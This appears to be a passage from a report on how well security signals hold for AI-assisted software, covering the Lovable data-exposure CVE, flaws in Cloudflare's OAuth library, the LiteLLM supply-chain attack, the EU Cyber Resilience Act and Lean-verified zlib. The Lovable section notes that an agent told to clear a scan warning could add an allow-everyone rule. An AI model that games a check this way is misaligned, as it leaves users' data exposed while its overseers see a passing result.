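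Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes finding the problem on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing one request, he got the site's whole user table, including about 500 people's email addresses. He and a colleague then wrote a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, recorded each page's requests to outside services, and resent them asking for all the data. This worked on 303 endpoints (addresses that answer such requests) in 170 projects, or 10.3% of the projects tested. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services.

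Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable, but an engineer at Palantir found the same problem independently and demonstrated it publicly on 14 April. The script never logged in or went beyond the home page, so it probably missed some exposed projects. The showcase also isn't a random sample of Lovable projects, so 10.3% isn't a reliable rate for the whole platform.

Ten days after the Palantir engineer's post, Lovable released a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had any access rule, but not whether the rule was right. Either of the tool library's possible rules would pass, so an agent told to clear the scan's warning could add the one that lets everybody in. Palmer's technical advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes the same limit in Lovable's publishing step, which warned about tables without row-level security but didn't necessarily show whether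 the rules were sufficient.

Palmer tested the 170 projects a month before the scan existed, so they don't count as failures of the scan. Linkable is closer to being one. When Palmer returned to it on 24 May, a Lovable employee was maintaining the site, and its access rules seemed to work for logged-in users. But when he removed the part of the request that identified the user, he could read everyone's records and add a new one that marked him as having paid. The site therefore seems to have had access rules that didn't work, and a scan that checks only whether rules exist would miss that. Palmer doesn't give a scan result for Linkable, so this case doesn't prove that an exposed site had passed.

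By Palmer's account, Lovable first denied the problem on social media and then deleted its posts. It confirmed receipt of his email but didn't answer it. He published the CVE on 29 May. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the copy of the record held by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The record still listed the dispute in April 2026.

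Lovable's objection is about who was responsible, and it doesn't contradict Palmer's evidence that the data was exposed. The scan also weakens that objection, because a customer who can't read database rules has little to go on except the platform's own check, and a pass looks like confirmation that she has done her part. A better scan would have to request data as Palmer did, both as a stranger and as a member who shouldn't have access, and check what comes back. Such a scan still seems needed, since broken access control was common in Deng and colleagues' 2026 audit, which drew partly on Lovable projects.

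### Cloudflare's reviewed OAuth library

In March 2025 Cloudflare published a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to their account on another service without sharing their password. The application sends the user to the service's approval page, along with a return address. Once the user agrees, the service sends a short-lived code to that address, and the application exchanges the code for a token that gives it access to the account. Cloudflare's library handles the service's side of this process, so a mistake in it can affect every service that uses it.

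Cloudflare wrote in the README that the library was largely written with the help of Claude and that this was "not 'vibe coded'". Security experts had read every line and compared it with the published OAuth standards. Cloudflare also left its prompts in the project's history, which makes this AI label much more informative than the usual single line naming a model. The README also warned that the library was very new, prerelease software.

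Cloudflare disclosed two vulnerabilities on 1 May, about seven weeks after it created the repository. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one of them, a missing check on the return address. Suppose Alice has already approved a calendar application. An attacker gets her to visit a malicious page, which sends her to the approval page with the calendar's name but the attacker's return address. Many services don't ask for approval again if a user has already approved an application, so the code goes straight to the attacker, who can use it to impersonate Alice. The library did check the address later, when the application exchanged the code for a token, but by then the attacker already had the code.

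The other flaw affected PKCE, a safeguard that makes an application prove it started the login before it can use the authorization code. OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025) reports that an attacker could make the library skip this check. It rates the flaw 5.3 (medium), while stack.watch's *Workers Oauth Provider* lists it at 9.8 (critical). A company that acts only on critical vulnerabilities would have treated the flaw as urgent or ignored it, depending on which list it used.

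The flaw in the return address resembles the one in the tool library's loan pages because both were missing checks, which left no bad line for a reviewer to notice. But Cloudflare's reviewers, unlike the volunteer, had the OAuth standards, which describe the check at length, and Cloudflare said that its experts had compared the code with them. The reviewers may have done so and still missed one of the best-known requirements in the field.

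The library's author wrote in the advisory that he had known about the requirement and thought about it while designing the library, but "forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code". He didn't blame Claude. The case is poor evidence that AI writes worse OAuth code than people do, because an expert working by hand could have forgotten the same check.

Cloudflare fixed both flaws promptly. A March 2026 copy of the README, in Ecosyste.ms' *workers-oauth-provider*, still has the review claim and doesn't mention the two CVEs, so anyone deciding how much to rely on the review would have to look up the advisories separately. The project had 1,742 stars by that month. stack.watch listed no further vulnerabilities for the first half of 2026, though few people may have looked for more.

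### Delve's certificates and the attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a widely used package that lets applications reach many AI models through one interface. In March 2026 it had two security credentials, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a company's controls, such as who can reach its systems and how it approves changes. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security. Neither requires the auditor to search the company's code for flaws.

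LiteLLM obtained both through Delve, a start-up that sold AI-assisted compliance. Two stories about these companies broke at about the same time, and people often tell them as one. The attack on LiteLLM is established, but the claim that Delve's audits were fake is an allegation.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. These versions searched the user's computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to an outside server, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but it tells anyone who installed or upgraded over a period of more than five hours to check whether they were affected.

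In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain how they believe attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build downloaded Trivy without specifying a version and ran a copy that attackers had compromised. That copy could read LiteLLM's publishing passwords because the passwords were permanent and every step of the build shared the same environment.

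LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main repository, and early evidence suggested that the attackers had uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. A source scan or code audit would have found nothing wrong. As with the event-stream attack, a build attestation might have helped, but only if users' tools rejected packages without one. Afterwards, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier releases with the source, separated the steps of its build, began replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones, and started signing its Docker images. Its explanation concerns how it published the package and applies whether people or agents wrote the code.

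An anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleges in *Delve* that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, produced identical reports, and relied on auditors who approved them without independent checks. Delve denies misleading its customers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, and that several clients, including Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors. Delve also left its investor Y Combinator, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from another compliance company. These departures show that Delve lost people's confidence, but they don't prove that it fabricated evidence. Even proof that it did so for some customers wouldn't show that LiteLLM's audit was false.

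The attack doesn't show whether the audit was genuine either. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) points out that these certifications are meant to show that a company has strong policies, and that malware can still get through. But SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on software dependencies, so a careful auditor might have asked about an unpinned scanner with access to publishing passwords. An honest auditor might also have read a sensible written policy and never examined that part of the build.

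If the allegations are true, careless customers got the same favourable report as careful ones, and the certificate would fail Edelman's condition. A buyer who sees only the logo on a website can't tell whether that happened. The full SOC 2 report would be more useful because it names the auditor and describes the tests.

### What manufacturers will have to declare in the EU

A company can sell software without a SOC 2 report. But the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, makes a security claim compulsory for most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Unlike Delve's certificates, this claim will be about the product itself.

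Under the Act as adopted, a manufacturer must assess the product's risks, prepare technical documentation, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. By signing, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the Act's essential requirements, which include no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, secure default settings, and protection of data from unauthorised access. The manufacturer must also list the product's main software components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

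For most products, the manufacturer does the checking:

| Type of product | Examples | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Photo editors, games | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software for running virtual machines | An outside body |
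| Critical | Smart-meter gateways, smartcards | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

Makers of open-source products in the two important classes can check their own work if they publish the technical documentation.

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. Its requirements for the products themselves, including the declaration and the CE mark, apply from 11 December 2027.

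For an ordinary product, the CE mark will be self-declared, like the tool library's badge, but a false declaration is illegal. National authorities can demand the documentation, test products and order them off the market, and fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Spence's terms, the Act raises the cost of the signal for careless makers by an amount that depends on how often the authorities catch them. A manufacturer can also sign in good faith and be wrong. A company selling the tool library's application could truthfully say that it knew of no vulnerabilities, even though the loan pages broke the requirement on unauthorised access.

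Much of the software in this field will fall outside the Act. It doesn't cover free software that a volunteer publishes without any commercial activity, and most ordinary websites aren't products under it. But a manufacturer that builds the volunteer's package into a commercial product must take due care that the package doesn't compromise security. The manufacturer would therefore have more reason than a stranger using the package to check more than its badges.

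### A verified program with a bug outside the proof

A mathematical proof can give stronger assurance than any scan or test because it covers every input the theorem describes. Lean is a programming language for writing both programs and proofs about them. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes one of the first attempts to have an AI do all of this for software in everyday use. De Moura is Lean's chief architect. With minimal human guidance, Claude converted zlib, a compression library found in countless systems, from C into Lean. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main one states, in effect, that

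decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. De Moura calls the size limit an artefact of how Claude built the proof. By June, Lean (2026) had a version in which the caller chooses the limit, and summarised the work as having "proved the code correct".

That summary is broader than the theorem. The theorem guarantees that people get their own data back after compressing it, which is the most important thing a compression library does. But it covers only data that the library itself has compressed, not damaged or malicious files. It would also hold for two functions that returned their input unchanged. Claude's version passed tests that rule this out, so part of the assurance still comes from testing.

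kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack the code. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on enormous numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation beforehand, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs.

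They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the program requested that much memory without first comparing the figure with the file's real size, a check that the ordinary unzip program makes. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

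The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. The computer kept that sum in a 64-bit number, which can't go above 2⁶⁴ − 1 and starts again from zero. If a file claimed the largest possible size, the calculation was

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers often use such errors to take over a program. This one affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

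Lean's developers responded quickly with a fix, released on 14 April. It also added checks to similar calculations so that any future overflow should cause a crash instead of corrupting memory.

The result counts in favour of verification, since neither bug was in the part that the theorems covered. kirancodes compares it with an earlier study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps. But the 105 million attempts are stronger evidence for Lean than for the theorem, which doesn't cover memory. Lean's type system prevents many memory errors whether or not anyone proves anything. Fuzzing that looks for crashes would also miss a program that returned the wrong data without crashing.

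De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" depends on the checker, as later events showed. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that could let a maliciously constructed proof of any statement, even a false one, pass the kernel's checks. They report that Patrick Hulin found one of the bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it didn't affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs. That method didn't protect against the other bug, which they fixed on 28 July. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have that bug, but an attacker could have got past both checkers by also exploiting a separate bug in nanoda.

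These bugs don't cast much doubt on the zlib theorem, because an honest proof is unlikely to trigger them. They matter more to a buyer who receives a proof from an unknown maker. The Ethereum Foundation also warns that a bug in the software that translates a person's theorem into the kernel's language could lead the kernel to accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Users of verified software therefore need to know what the theorem states and what the proof relies on.

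### Signals that exposed a flaw

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits presents a proof, a few lines long, of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean 4.33.1 displayed the blue marks that normally indicate success. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a proof, and that list exposed this one as false.

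The trick depended on a function that extracts part of a text. For a single character at a position far beyond the end of any real text, the function's logical definition returned nothing, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used one result to prove that the extract was empty and the other to prove that it wasn't. This contradiction made it possible to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

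A reader who looked only at the blue marks would have accepted the proof, but Lean's command for listing assumptions would have shown three standard ones and a fourth, which meant that the proof relied on compiled code as well as the kernel. That wouldn't have proved the theorem false, but it would have been a specific reason for suspicion. Trail of Bits built the false proof itself and already knew where the problem was, so this example shows what the list can reveal, but it doesn't show how many people check it.

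Trying to earn a signal can also uncover mistakes. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow at GitHub in which agents study a codebase, write down what it should do and try to prove that it does. On three real codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Like a test count, the number of theorems is weak evidence, because some may state very little. The bugs are better evidence, since the proof attempts exposed them in software that people had already written.

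De Moura explains that this works because a proof cannot be completed if the program doesn't meet its specification, so whoever is writing the proof has to find out why. He gives the example of Rabia, a method that lets a group of servers agree on a result. While verifying Rabia with a new tool, researchers in Singapore found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two other tools had missed.

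An agent trying to prove that the tool library's members can read only their own loans would get stuck in the same way. But somebody would first have to write down that loans are private, as they would for a custom scanner rule.
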